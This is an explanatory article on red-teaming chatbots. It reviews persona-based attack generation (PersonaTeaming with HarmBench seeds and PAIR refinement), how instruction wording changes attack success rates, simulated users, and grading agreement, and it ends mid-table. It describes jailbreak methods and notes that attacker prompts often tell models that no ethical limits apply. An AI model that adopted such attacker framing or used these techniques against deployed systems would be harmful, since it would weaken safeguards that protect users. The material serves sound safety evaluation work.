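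Participants also objected to replies that contained no insult. They consistently rated replies as harmful if they treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it through personal effort. An outsider might well have graded such a reply as sensible career advice.

One participant said that without having lived through the stereotype, "you can't ask deeper questions." This is plausible, but the study had no participants without that experience, so it can't show what they would have missed. Kim and colleagues call for a direct comparison of the two groups.

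The harms are better documented. Distress and negative emotions rose during the session, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of about 1, conventionally considered large. Participants became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group (0.47), although the second result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly.

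Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some began to believe what the chatbot wrote about them, because they took it for society's real opinion. Even a man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having used his own experiences to try to make a chatbot call him inferior.

Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and only one asked to finish early. A team therefore shouldn't assume that people will ask to stop when the work starts to hurt them. Observers with training in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and anyone who quit still got full pay. The study didn't test whether these safeguards worked. It also had no control group, so some of the distress may come from reading hostile text in general. There was no follow-up to show how long the effects lasted.

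Kim and colleagues suggest counting safe replies as achievements too. Otherwise, the red teamer succeeds only when the chatbot insults them. The wording of a role prompt can help with this. Martin's red teamer has to "find out whether" the assistant suggests sesame, so either result completes the task.

### How PersonaTeaming works

PersonaTeaming, a method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple, gives the persona to the attacker model. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried it on GPT-4o. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added five more targets and an interactive version.

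The process begins with a seed prompt, a plain request that the attacker model then rewrites. Both papers use up to 150 seeds from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A harmless equivalent for the supermarket would be "Suggest a lunch for someone with a sesame allergy."

Next, the method needs a persona, which can be a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. An expert's profile covers basic facts such as age and job, then professional background and habits. The researchers wrote two expert profiles, one for a political strategist and one for a historian with revisionist views. An ordinary user's profile has more demographic detail, including ethnicity, religion, politics and wealth. The researchers wrote profiles of this kind for a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor.

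The team can assign one persona to every seed or have a model generate personas to suit each seed. To generate one, the model writes a new persona, and GPT-4o scores both it and the current persona from 0 to 1. The score depends on the persona's background and habits, how well its skills fit the seed, and whether it offers an unusual angle. The search keeps the persona with the higher score and chooses the new one in a tie, which stops it from settling on a single persona.

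GPT-4o then rewrites the seed as the persona would put it. In the supermarket's case, a nurse coming off a night shift might mention her sesame allergy and ask what she can grab from the deli counter and eat in the car. The target replies, perhaps suggesting a falafel wrap with tahini sauce. Finally, GPT-4o judges whether the reply is unsafe.

The baseline was RainbowPlus, an existing method that rewrites seeds by combining a risk category with an attack style, such as deliberate misspelling. The table shows the results of adding personas to it. Diversity is 1 minus a measure of how many words the prompts share, so a higher score means less repetition.

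| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Success rate, GPT-4o | Mean success rate, six targets | Mean diversity, as reported | Mean diversity, from per-target results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 | 0.595 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21.0% | 0.553 | 0.498 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 | 0.543 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 | 0.532 |
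| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 | 0.607 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 | 0.670 |

The revisionist historian persona had the highest success rate, but its prompts were more repetitive than the baseline's because a fixed persona gives every prompt something in common. Generated ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts but succeeded hardly more often than the baseline. Generated expert personas did better than the baseline on both success and variety, and Deng and colleagues consider them the best compromise.

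The last two columns should match, but for the fixed personas, the 2026 paper's results for individual targets average lower than the means it reports. If the individual results are right, using one fixed expert reduces variety more than those means suggest.

Adding targets also weakened one of the 2025 findings. On GPT-4o, every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the success rate. Across six targets, the mother and yoga instructor personas produced success rates slightly below the baseline. Generated expert personas still helped on average, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the success rate was 19% with or without them.

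The diversity score only counts words. "What can I cook for someone who can't eat sesame?" and the same question about gluten would look repetitive, although they test different dangers. Two differently worded questions about sesame would look diverse. The researchers therefore added two measures based on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. One subtracts the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful prompt, then averages the distances between the resulting differences:

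distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖, summed over all pairs of the n differences a

The other measure does the same with the original seed in place of the unsuccessful prompt. Generated personas of ordinary users had the highest average on both measures, so their prompts vary in more than vocabulary. But even these measures describe only the prompts, and a varied set of prompts can keep exposing the same weakness.

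A more serious problem is that the researchers never sent the seeds unaltered. They tried persona generation without RainbowPlus, and on one target, Qwen2.5-72B, the prompts from generated users were almost identical to the seeds. These near-copies succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 10% for RainbowPlus and 15% for RainbowPlus with generated experts. Some of the rewriting may therefore have made the requests less effective on that model. The researchers also did not check GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones, so an apparent gain could partly reflect how a persona's style affects those verdicts.

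The attacker model gets the same instruction for both types of persona, which is to turn the seed into a harmful prompt that suits the persona. Even an "ordinary user", such as a mother, therefore makes a harmful request. None of the personas represents somebody like Martin, who means no harm and trusts a bad answer.

Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and objectives raise the success rate, while demographic details mainly add variety. They call this finding preliminary, and the comparison is confounded because the expert profiles also listed skills in manipulation and persuasion. A cleaner test would give the yoga instructor persona a motive and change nothing else.

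### What practitioners did with their own personas

The interactive version lets red teamers write a persona in their own words. The tool then rewrites seeds to fit the persona and suggests further edits. Deng and colleagues tried the tool with 11 people who test generative AI in industry. The testers spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using fixed risk categories and attack styles, and 30 using personas.

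Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona about themselves, usually with their hobbies and often with their background. When they invented someone, they tended to write about skills; one participant created a spy who speaks three languages. They were also bolder with invented people. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," said one. The researchers think the distance of an invented persona could protect red teamers from some of the strain, but they warn that it may also move the prompts further from real users' experience.

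All the participants said the tool produced prompts they wouldn't have thought of, even from their own personas. They used its suggestions for brainstorming and rarely followed them exactly. For instance, one read a suggestion about a persona's technical expertise and decided to write about someone who lacked technical support and had a deadline. Several changed their personas after seeing the results.

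Participants did not want the tool to replace human red teamers. One said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Another wanted the system to work out what a persona would care about, such as a journalist's need to protect sources. Participants also suggested adding edge cases from real incidents.

People who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), and people who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues infer that editing is the more productive use of time. But people may also have written new personas because their attacks kept failing. The paper also seems to contradict itself about the participant who wrote the most personas, reporting no successful attacks in one passage and one successful attack in another. With 11 participants, an error like this could noticeably change the correlation between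 personas and success.

Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so they'd had 20 minutes of practice before they reached the personas. The researchers also recruited participants through their own network. The study is good evidence that practitioners can work with personas and enjoy it, but it can't show that personas find more failures than the other methods.

### Whether a simulated persona can stand in for a person

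PersonaTeaming does not compare its yoga instructor persona with real yoga instructors. Other researchers have compared simulated people with real ones, but mostly in surveys, text ratings and customer service tasks. How well a simulation works depends on what the team wants it to replace.

The supermarket might want a model to grade replies as a particular group of customers would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale, with or without an instruction to answer as a member of some group. The researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread of 43,402 ratings by human annotators from those groups.

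They measured similarity as 1 − EMD/(K − 1), where K is the number of points on the scale (here five) and EMD is the earth mover's distance. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by how many points it moves. Identical spreads score 1, and spreads entirely at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

One of their examples is a sweary Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint, and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, when told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". Its similarity to the women's answers was 0.67, barely above the 0.64 its answer without a profile would score. For men, the profile raised the score from 0.76 to 0.91.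 Four people per group are too few to say much about men and women in general, but the example shows how a persona can reduce a divided group to a single opinion.

Over the whole dataset, models without a profile were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile seemed to do little on average to models trained to follow instructions, but it moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and profiles that combined two attributes made it worse. Larger models had the same problem.

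If these results carry over to red teaming, telling a judge to "grade this as a Black customer would" could make its verdicts less like those of Black customers. Occhipinti and colleagues advise caution for this reason. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the most capable current systems might do better. They also took the ratings from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters and didn't compare these with written answers.

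*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found a similar flattening, with models often giving very similar answers when they played groups that differ substantially in real life. Adding detail to personas may not help much. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that removing demographic and personality data from the personas had no consistent effect on how closely they matched the people they represented. One model got worse without the demographic data, then improved when the personality data was also removed.

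A team might instead want a model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. As a result, the AI agents they were testing succeeded more often than with real people. A supermarket that relied on such users could easily overestimate its assistant. A simulated Martin would state the allergy clearly and answer every question, while the real Martin might mention it halfway through a complaint about the bus.

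The errors also vary between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which included participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that the disparities grew with age. The simulated users were also politer than real ones and asked more questions.

The evidence for using simulators to compare assistants is more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. The best simulators had profiles describing a user's background and message style, and their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements. That could be enough to choose the better of two very different versions of an assistant, but it is much weaker support for using a simulator to find an unusual failure, such as a recipe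 for a baby that includes honey.

For that job, a model may be more useful for describing a group than for role-playing one of its members. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites research in which models described the spread of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play. The supermarket could ask a model what people with coeliac disease tend to worry about when they shop, and draft a persona from the answer. When the stakes are high, Deng and colleagues recommend that someone from the relevant community review such a persona or, ideally, help to write it. They also advise describing a persona's circumstances instead of what its group is supposedly like. A customer with coeliac disease could correct the draft in about an hour, and would probably add a few things the model left out.

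## How the wording of instructions changes what is found

Suppose two groups of red teamers test the supermarket's assistant with the same scenarios and time limit. One group's instructions are "find out whether it ever suggests unsafe food". The other group's instructions add "for example, a dish with hidden sesame". The second group will probably find the hummus problem sooner, but it may also spend all its time on sesame.

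Feffer and colleagues compare the effect of instruction wording on red-teaming results to the framing effect in psychology, in which people make different choices when the same problem is worded differently. They examined the instructions behind the 228 exercises and methods in their collection, then ran an experiment in which an attacker model worked from 45 sets of instructions.

### Instructions for people and for models

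The review found that instructions differ in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrow the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, and whether they define what counts as harmful. The other nine are the expertise required, the system under attack and how to access it, the rules of conduct, the red teamer's role, the method of judging success, the format for findings, limits on time or attempts, whether everyone works at the same time, and the rewards.

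Red-teaming instructions run from a single line to more than 500 words, and exercises last from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some instructions don't define what counts as harmful, while others list categories of harm with criteria for each. Two teams could therefore test the same chatbot for the same harm using instructions that have almost nothing in common.

Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest topics or strategies, and often include rules of engagement. One exercise for security professionals told them not to delete any data, but to document cases where they could have. Instructions for models usually open with a role, followed by a goal and a strict output format that other software can read. Many also tell the model that no ethical or legal limits apply to it. This difference makes sense because a person with too few limits could do real damage, while an attacker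 model's safety training may make it refuse the task.

For the supermarket, a dietitian's instruction sheet might begin "Your goal is to find out whether the assistant suggests dishes that contain sesame" and include a rule against placing real orders. The attacker model's prompt might begin "You are an experienced tester of recipe assistants" and include a request for 20 messages in a numbered list. If the dietitian and the model then find different failures, the difference in instructions could be part of the reason.

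### How the experiment worked

Feffer and colleagues started with five real instruction templates, all written for people. Instructions for models are so closely tied to particular software that changing one feature at a time is hard.

| Template | Original task | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Get a chatbot to say offensive or harmful things | 169 | Yes (topics to try) | No |
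| Meta | Get a chatbot to use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a South Korean university | Find stereotypes about regional universities | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan, an AI security company | Look for security flaws in computer systems | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Make AI agents misbehave, in a competition | 373 | Yes | Yes |

A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of the five templates for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 sets of instructions. For the supermarket, the levels might be "harm from food", "allergic reactions", and "allergic reactions, such as hummus for a child who can't eat sesame".

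The same model then read each set and wrote 100 requests. Sending these requests directly to the targets did not work, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an existing method in which the attacker model revises a prompt after seeing the target's reply and a score. The targets were five open-weight models, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave valid results. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

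Raw success rates can mislead here because the features of the instructions overlap. For example, the longest template also has examples, so a high rate for long instructions could be due to either feature. The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each feature's contribution while holding the others constant:

log-odds of success = baseline + level of detail + length + examples + definitions + target + harm + template

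The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last three terms give each target, kind of harm and template its own starting level, so that an easy target doesn't make a set of instructions look more effective than it is.

### What the success rates show

The table gives the raw rates across all five targets.

| Feature of the instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | Overall |
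|---|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| With definitions | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Low detail | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
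| Medium detail | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| High detail | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

All four features were statistically significant in the mixed model, though definitions only barely (p = 0.042). Length was the strongest predictor. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping enough to compensate. They also think an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may trigger a refusal.

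Long instructions have the highest raw success rate, but short ones rank highest after adjustment in the mixed model. This is probably because long instructions more often had examples, and the model attributes part of their success to the examples.

As instructions became more specific, success rates for autonomy and physical harm fell at each step. Only psychological harm rebounded at the most specific level, by enough to give the overall figures a shallow U shape. Those figures could mislead a team testing for physical harm into choosing very specific instructions over moderately specific ones, even though very specific instructions had the lowest success rate for that harm.

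The effect of detail also differed between targets, which the separate curves do not show. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at low detail to about 5% at the other two levels, perhaps because naming a dangerous act triggered the model's safeguards. On Mistral Small, the rate rose from 11.5% to 15.0% and then 15.7%.

The levels differ in subject as well as in amount of detail. For autonomy, the low level is about people losing control over their own decisions, the medium level is about copyright, and the high level adds a request for a long passage from a particular novel. Because each kind of harm had only one subcategory and one specific example, the rebound for psychological harm could be due to the particular example the researchers chose.

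### Why five templates are too few

The evidence on examples and definitions is much weaker than 20,812 replies would suggest. The researchers compared the templates that already had examples, Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's, with the three that didn't, instead of adding or removing examples while keeping the rest of the instructions the same. The templates also differ in tone, purpose and length, and any of these could explain the gap. More replies would not fix this, because there would still be only five templates.

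Length has the same problem, since the templates originally ranged from 73 to 373 words. Feffer and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with one attack each from short (KAIST), medium (Gray Swan) and long (Anthropic) instructions, so the examples differ in template as well as length.

The labels are also doubtful. The researchers gave each rewritten set the labels of its original template, assuming that rewriting preserved the structure. But the model that did the rewriting received a definition of the harm every time, and sometimes copied it into the new version. One rewritten version of Anthropic's template, which counts as having no definition, defines copyright harm in its second sentence. Meta's template counts as having no examples, yet a high-detail version of it names the novel to reproduce. The supermarket therefore can't use this experiment to predict what would happen if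 it added a definition to its own sheet.

Some templates also fitted their new task badly. Gray Swan's was written for people testing computer systems, and a rewritten version still directs the attacker model to its "University contact" for questions. One opening request from this template was to check whether a roof hatch could be opened without a key. Another, meant to test for copyright violations, was for the first stanza of Poe's "The Raven", which has long been out of copyright. A request from the UK AI Security Institute's template was only for an explanation of climate change.

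A target can answer such requests in full without doing anything wrong. These requests resemble the poorly chosen prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an earlier study. PAIR may have made some of the requests more harmful later, but a low success rate could still mean that the attacker asked for the wrong things rather than that the target resisted.

The results also depend on a single judge. One reply that it counted as a violation filled in a branding form for an energy drink with Red Bull's name and a description of its logo. The success rate gives that reply the same weight as dangerous technical instructions. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different rates.

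### What happened with a frontier model

The researchers repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, which they do not name while the paper is under review. They report that this confirmed their main findings, but the results in the appendix are more mixed.

When the frontier model was the target, level of detail, examples and definitions were still significant, though level of detail and examples only barely so. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, was not significant (p = 0.33). Length was still highly significant when the frontier model was analysed together with the original five, but that result mostly reflects those five.

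When the frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, success rates went up. Length and level of detail remained significant, but examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.18) were not significant in the main tests. Both became highly significant once the researchers removed the template term from the regression. They argue, correctly, that examples and definitions never vary within a template, so their effects are hard to separate from the template's. But without the template term, differences caused by something else in the templates can appear as effects of examples and definitions, so the original result is more cautious.

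### How much instructions matter compared with the target

Feffer and colleagues also compared the size of these effects. In the main experiment, a typical shift (one standard deviation) from one target to another changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical shift between kinds of harm by a factor of 1.24. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

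They conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target. This holds for their five open-weight targets, but adding the frontier model raised the typical shift between targets from 1.31 to about 5.7. The choice of target can therefore matter much more when some targets are far better defended than others.

Counting the choice of harm as wording is also strange. Asking about physical instead of psychological harm changes the red teamer's task, whereas a framing effect comes from describing the same task in different words. Length, examples and definitions are closer to framing, but the researchers observed these features and did not assign them.

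The four features together explained about 6% of the variation in success, or about 10% with the target, harm and template added. Most of the variation was between individual attacks. A team that rewrites its instructions may well get a different success rate but will not be able to predict which attacks succeed.

Feffer and colleagues' more basic claim, that instructions affect what an attacker model does, is easier to accept. They admit it is almost a foregone conclusion, because language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in prompts. Their examples show that instructions can change the content of attacks as well as the success rate. With the same target, harm and level of detail, Gray Swan's template led to an attack about a forum moderator searching for distressed users, and Anthropic's led to one about a therapist speaking to a client.

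### Evidence from human red teamers

The experiment included no human red teamers, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people. An attacker model may follow an example very closely, while an experienced dietitian might ignore it. People also get bored, and they can ask the organiser to explain an unclear sentence.

Indirect evidence suggests that wording affects how people perform tasks. Feffer and colleagues cite studies in which clearer instructions changed how crowdworkers performed, and others in which telling people to "be creative" helped on some tasks, depending on what else the instructions said. But they found little work on how wording affects people who are trying to make an AI system misbehave.

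One study they cite on specificity, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), had 15 machine learning practitioners write and refine criteria for an AI judge, which is a different task from instructing red teamers. A paper on the same software, *EvalAssist* (2025), reports that some users tailored their criteria too closely to a single example, while others wrote criteria so vague that the judge had to work out what they meant. People writing instructions for red teamers could easily make either mistake, but neither paper tests whether they do or how it affects the failures red teamers find.

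Studies of human red teaming have mostly varied something other than the wording of the instructions. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) randomly assigned people to different models but gave them fairly open-ended instructions with a list of example topics. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* measured one group before and after the same activity. Deng and colleagues changed the software that their 11 practitioners used from one session to the next.

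STAR, the Google DeepMind project that assembled instructions from parameters, comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. But the parameters that Weidinger and colleagues varied at random change the task itself, and the main results don't compare the levels of adversariality. Their comparison with more open-ended instructions used data from earlier exercises, so it can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the exercises.

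No experiment found so far gives human red teamers the same task and varies only the wording. The supermarket could run one itself by randomly giving half its red teamers a sheet with examples and the other half the same sheet without them. Someone who doesn't know which sheet led to which replies would then grade them.

If examples raised the success rate from 14.4% to 21.7%, the supermarket would need about 430 conversations with each sheet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take around 170 hours in total at STAR's pace, and longer if each person has several conversations, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

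The supermarket should also count how many different failures each group finds. Feffer and colleagues' statistics measure only success rates, which can go up while coverage goes down, for instance if the sheet mentions hummus and everyone then asks about hummus.

### Reporting the instructions with the result

Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate is impossible to interpret without knowing the instructions that produced it. They also point out that finding few harms of one kind may be due as much to the instructions as to the system.

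The simplest solution is to print the full instructions beside the success rate. For automated red teaming, these should include the attacker model's prompt and any version that another model rewrote. Some organisations withhold their instructions because they could help people misuse a system. Feffer and colleagues recommend that these organisations describe the instructions on the thirteen dimensions instead. This helps, but their own experiment shows that a label such as "no definitions" can be wrong, so an outside reviewer should ideally see the full text.

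A team should also keep the instructions the same when it compares two versions of a system. Suppose the supermarket reports a success rate of 15% one year and 10% the next, but removed the examples from its sheet between the two tests. Feffer and colleagues found a gap of about the same proportion between templates with and without examples, so the assistant may not have improved. The supermarket could check by running the old sheet on the new assistant.

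## How human verdicts become a yardstick

However a team words its instructions, somebody has to decide which replies are violations. Before the supermarket lets a model judge thousands of replies, it needs people to grade a smaller set so that it can compare the model's verdicts with theirs. These human verdicts, called reference labels, only work as a yardstick if the graders apply the same standard, and recent studies have found that experts often don't.

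### How a team makes reference labels

Suppose the attacker model has collected 5,000 replies from the recipe assistant, and two dietitians have time to grade 400. If 2% of the replies are violations, a random 400 will contain only about eight, which is too few to measure how well a judge catches them.

The supermarket could give the dietitians 200 replies chosen at random and 200 that a rough first judge flagged, and record which is which so that it can weight them later. The random replies give the dietitians a chance to find problems that the judge missed. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), six models screened 8,666 conversations with companion chatbots, and a person reviewed 2,295 that at least four of the models had called unsafe. A conversation that all six models wrongly passed never reached a person, so the labels can't be used to find out what such models tend to miss.

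Random sampling is enough when violations are common. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested what eight models told users who planned to treat a serious illness without seeing a doctor. More than a quarter of the models' first replies gave unsafe guidance, so 50 random conversations per model contained plenty of examples.

The next step is to write the rubric. Jamil and Schmitt used three labels: safe, unsafe, and a middle one for replies that disclosed relevant facts about medication without recommending anything. They also specified that a warning doesn't make unsafe advice safe. The supermarket needs the same rule, or one dietitian will pass "try hummus, but do check for allergens" and the other won't.

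Middle labels are hard to apply. Jamil and Schmitt note that replies are especially hard to grade when they combine a refusal with some of the relevant medication facts, the kind of reply their middle label was meant for. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers and refined them over 11 rounds with clinicians, who still had difficulty with "partly met". But with only two labels, the dietitians would have to call the granola with a reminder to check the package label either fine or a violation, and nobody could tell afterwards that they had hesitated.

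The graders then practise together, discuss the cases they disagree on, and fix the rubric. Their grades can diverge again later, so Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked agreement between their clinicians after every 30 conversations. Practice replies should stay out of the final sample. Mock and colleagues compared judges on the same 30 conversations their clinicians used for calibration, so some labels came from people who were still working out the rubric.

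For the real grading, each person works alone, without knowing which model wrote a reply. Jamil and Schmitt also gave each physician the replies in a different order. Mock and colleagues had clinicians record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's. A dietitian who sees that the judge passed a falafel wrap may pass it too, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Finally, the team settles disagreements between raters. Jamil and Schmitt's physicians discussed theirs until they had one label for each reply. Bentley and colleagues took the majority of three clinicians and used the psychologist's rating for the single item on which all three differed. Mock and colleagues found no majority on 46 of 658 items and left those out when they compared judges. The judge they chose matched the majority on 91% of the remaining items, where at least two clinicians had agreed.

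Whatever the method, the team should keep the original verdicts and the reasons for them, and mark the replies that it could not settle. If the file has only the final labels, readers can't tell that the granola case was less clear-cut than the hummus case.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of replies that two graders label the same way. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that would occur by chance:

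kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here are two pairs of graders, each with 100 replies.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 15 | 1 |
| Both pass | 75 | 90 |
| Only grader A flags | 5 | 4 |
| Only grader B flags | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 91% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 89.6% |
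| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.13 |

In the first pair, each grader flags 20 replies and passes 80. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the replies and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69. In the second pair, A flags five replies and B flags six, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.6%, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / 0.104 = 0.13.

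The first pair has "substantial" agreement and the second only "slight", by the customary bands given in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026). The second pair's 91% comes almost entirely from replies that were obviously fine. The two graders flagged ten replies between them, and both flagged only one of those. A grader who passed every reply without reading it would agree with A on 95% of them, with a kappa of 0.

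Experts can agree often and still have a low kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists checked a model's annotations of research transcripts. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly all the annotations were correct.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common violations are. Suppose two dietitians each catch 90% of violations and correctly pass 95% of acceptable replies, and make their mistakes independently. If 20% of the replies are violations, their kappa will be about 0.67. If only 2% are, it will be about 0.23, although the dietitians are just as accurate. A team therefore can't compare kappas from samples with very different violation rates.

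Some researchers also report a version called PABAK, which for two labels is just twice the percentage agreement minus 1. It gives 0.80 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second, so it hides the problem again. Looking directly at the flagged replies is more useful. In the first pair, 75% of the two graders' flags were on replies that both had flagged, compared with 18% in the second.

Small samples add uncertainty. If A had flagged one more of the replies that B flagged, the second pair's kappa would have risen from 0.13 to 0.29. The supermarket should publish the four counts along with kappa and its margin of error.

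### Who should do the grading

Crowd workers are cheap enough that several can grade each reply, which suits violations that any attentive reader would notice. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters with written instructions but no worked examples listened to spoken dialogues with planted unsafe turns. They caught about 97% of them, but also flagged about 15% of the safe dialogues. Disguised attacks are probably harder to grade. Annotators who relabelled an existing set of prompts for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) judged 18.7% of the supposedly safe adversarial prompts harmful, compared with 7.0% of the supposedly safe ordinary ones.

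Trained red teamers know how attacks work, so they may notice when a target reveals information in five harmless-looking pieces after refusing to give it all at once. But they also have a reason to judge their own attacks successful. STAR's red teamers recorded whether they thought the model had broken the rule, and other people then graded the dialogue.

Experts are necessary when spotting the violation takes knowledge, as with the sesame in hummus. They are expensive. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark with 100 core cases, needed 12,747 expert annotations. Experts also differ in strictness. Two clinicians graded 50 answers for *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), and all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. If only one clinician had graded the answers, the judges' apparent accuracy would have depended partly on which one it was.

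Members of an affected group may recognise an insult that others miss. Nobody seems to have given the same replies to all four kinds of grader, but STAR compared people inside and outside the group an attack targeted.

### STAR's matched annotators and arbitrators

Weidinger and colleagues normally matched annotators to the group concerned, and gave medical topics to medical professionals and public-interest topics to fact-checkers. For comparison, they had people outside the group grade some of the dialogues on hate speech and stereotypes. The table shows how often each set of annotators thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

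| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Only the difference for hate speech is significant on its own. The combined figure for outsiders is also doubtful. The paper's text gives it as 30%, and even 39% is strange, because a combined rate should lie between the rates for its two parts, and both are 41%.

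Members of the group were more likely to flag indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to flag replies in which the model failed to challenge something the user had said. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain this pattern, so the two sets of annotators seem to have applied somewhat different standards. Only 17% of the dialogues had annotators of both kinds, so part of the gap could come from differences between the dialogues.

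A higher rate also doesn't prove that the matched annotators were more accurate, since there is no independent answer to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to decide whether it is an insult, which is reasonable but concerns who should set the standard rather than who is more accurate.

Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the dialogue and both explanations, then added a third rating and explained it. The researchers kept all three ratings.

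In a sample of their explanations, arbitrators usually weighed both arguments and often identified the exact point in dispute, such as whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype. The study doesn't test whether a second arbitrator would have reached the same verdict. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart, too close to trigger arbitration, so annotators could disagree about whether there was a violation at all without anyone arbitrating.

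Agreement among all the graders was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders.

### How far experts agree

Recent studies in medicine and mental health, including the two mental health studies already described, have produced very different figures. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) had a second radiologist relabel the possible answers to 200 questions, using the first radiologist's written rules. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked psychiatrists to rate chatbot replies to people with mental health problems.

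| Study | Graders | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 conversations, five ratings each | 74.7% unanimous; alpha 0.77 |
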